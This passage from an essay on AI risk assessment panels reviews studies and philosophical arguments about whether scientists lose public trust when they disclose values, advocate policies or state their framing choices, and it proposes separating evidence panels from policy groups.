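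The Safety Report has had published principles and procedures since February 2024. They require Bengio and the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and they allow for dissenting views in the text. The UK government last updated the notice about these rules in July 2025, when it revised the list of advisers. Readers can learn from the rules how the writers should settle a disagreement, but not how they settled the most important one in 2026, over which risks to drop.

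### Do scientists lose trust when they are open?

Authors may fear that admitting to value judgements will damage their credibility. Researchers have tested whether it does in several experiments, mostly with individual scientists rather than panels.

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, ranging from a plain research finding to a call for a particular policy. People found the scientist about equally credible in five versions, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ between the versions. Advocacy in itself therefore did little harm, though the effect depended on the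 policy he advocated.

Disclosing values, however, may make a scientist less credible. Kevin Elliott and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this in two online experiments, again about bisphenol A, reported in *Values in Environmental Research* (2017). In the first, an invented scientist assessed whether the chemical harms people, and in the second the scientist recommended a policy. Some participants also read that the scientist prioritized public health or economic growth. The effect depended on whether participants shared the scientist's values, whether the conclusion went against those values, and whether the scientist recommended a policy.

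Daniel Hicks and Emilio Lobato repeated the first experiment with about 1,000 Americans in *Values Disclosures and Trust in Science* (2022) and found that trust depended heavily on which value the scientist disclosed. People trusted a scientist who put public health first more than one who put economic growth first, largely regardless of their own priorities. They also trusted the scientist more when the scientist concluded that the chemical causes harm. If the same holds for AI, authors who admit to being cautious about danger would lose little trust, while authors who admit to worrying about the cost of regulation may be trusted less. The second group would then have a reason to stay silent, and readers would see only one kind of disclosure.

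More recent studies suggest that open partisanship harms credibility more. In *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang told some of 4,260 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Donald Trump's supporters who were told this trusted the journal less and requested its COVID-19 articles 38 per cent less often. In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg asked about 3,700 Americans to rate fictional academics. The more strongly political an academic's posts were, in either direction, the less credible people found the academic.

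Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society Across 68 Countries* (2025), and 52 per cent thought scientists should be more involved in making policy. Being open about uncertainty seems unlikely to damage trust much. In five experiments with 5,780 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a range around a figure reduced trust only slightly (*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*).

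None of these experiments tested a framing statement. The invented scientist in the bisphenol study revealed a personal priority, whereas a framing statement describes a joint decision and its alternatives. Its readers would mostly be officials, who may already assume that every report has an angle. Zhang's result is probably the closest guide to what would happen if an assessment body took sides, because it concerns an institution's endorsement, and the damage came from people who disagreed with it.

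### The case against transparency

The philosopher Stephen John argues in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) that openness can destroy trust that scientists deserve. Most people can't check scientific claims and have to rely on experts. They decide whom to trust partly by comparing what scientists do with their own picture of good science, which is often wrong. Many imagine that proper scientists keep all values out of their work and draw conclusions from the data alone. When they see how scientists really work, they think something has gone wrong, even if the work is sound.

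John's example is Climategate. In 2009 hackers released emails in which climate researchers at the University of East Anglia spoke rudely of critics and discussed how to present awkward data. Several inquiries found that the researchers had not falsified their results, but the emails looked damning to people who expected scientists to be detached and to follow strict rules. John argues that publishing such material can leave the public with more false beliefs than before, so scientists have no general duty to be transparent. A better public understanding of science would remove the problem.

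The same could happen to AI assessors. Suppose the UN panel published minutes showing that members had argued for two hours over whether to call a risk "severe" or "serious". Someone who thinks of science as measurement might decide that the panel makes up its findings, although careful people often argue about wording.

C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021) that experts who have to justify everything to outsiders may start to choose what is easy to justify. An AI panel could drop a risk that worries its specialists because the reasons take ten pages to explain, and keep a less important one because it has a striking statistic.

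The same affair gives John's critics a good reply. The emails came out anyway, and the inquiries that cleared the researchers of fraud also criticised them for not being open enough. Secrecy protects trust only while it lasts, so authors who expect leaks do better to explain their choices first, in their own words.

Elliott replies in *A Taxonomy of Transparency in Science* (2022) that transparency comes in many forms, and that scientists should choose what to reveal, to whom and how. This answers much of John's objection. A framing statement is harder to misread than raw emails and minutes because it includes an explanation. It also doesn't have to reach everyone, because journalists, campaigners and officials can read it and challenge its authors on behalf of people who never read it.

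John's argument also concerns the trust that scientists deserve, and a report can deserve trust in one respect but not another. Someone whose main concern is discrimination has every reason to believe the 2026 Safety Report's findings on cyberattacks but no reason to adopt its priorities. If the authors don't explain how they chose the eight risks, this person may trust the list as much as the findings, and losing that trust does no harm because it isn't warranted.

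The philosopher Andrew Schroeder raises a harder problem for transparency in *Democratic Values* (2021): knowing an expert's values doesn't tell a layperson what the expert would have concluded with different ones. A reader who learns that EFSA made cautious assumptions about bisphenol A can't work out what the safe dose would be under less cautious ones. Disclosing values is therefore of limited use unless authors also show how the result changes under other values, as the IPCC did with its two figures for methane. Schroeder himself would rather have scientists use values that the public has endorsed through democratic procedures, much as Codex wants officials to set the risk assessment policy. That works less well internationally, where the governments involved include democracies and dictatorships.

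### Recommending openly

Assessors can also avoid hidden recommendations by stating their recommendations openly. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a capacity-building network, a global fund, a data framework, and an AI office in the UN. Readers knew what the body's members wanted and could look for places where this might have affected their account of the risks.

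Readers could also see what the Advisory Body had considered and rejected. It discussed an international AI agency with the power to monitor and enforce rules, and explained why it did not propose one yet. The scientific panel can't easily do this, as Bengio found when a reporter asked him about a similar body at the launch.

The Advisory Body had an effect despite its openness. The General Assembly adopted two of its seven proposals, the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, by consensus. The United Nations credits both the Advisory Body's recommendations and an agreement that governments had reached in 2024 for their creation. But these were among the least controversial proposals, and governments may have agreed to them because neither can regulate anything.

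Stating recommendations openly doesn't reveal the other framing choices. The Advisory Body's members still had to choose their categories and decide how much evidence was enough, and knowing that they wanted a global fund doesn't tell a reader which risks they left out. They also said openly that they wanted most of the new institutions to be part of the UN, which had appointed them, but this recommendation still suited the UN.

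The Advisory Body could risk annoying people because it dissolved after publishing its report. The scientific panel has to return to the same governments every year, including some that reject nearly everything the others want. If it had recommended licences for advanced models in July, opponents of licensing might have dismissed its evidence on cyberattacks too, as Trump's supporters did with *Nature*'s articles on COVID-19.

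It is probably best to have both a panel that assesses the evidence and separate, temporary groups that recommend policies. Two groups with different goals could each state their goals and make recommendations using the panel's evidence. Governments would then see which disagreements come from the evidence and which from the goals. This would work only if the panel had covered the risks that both groups care about.
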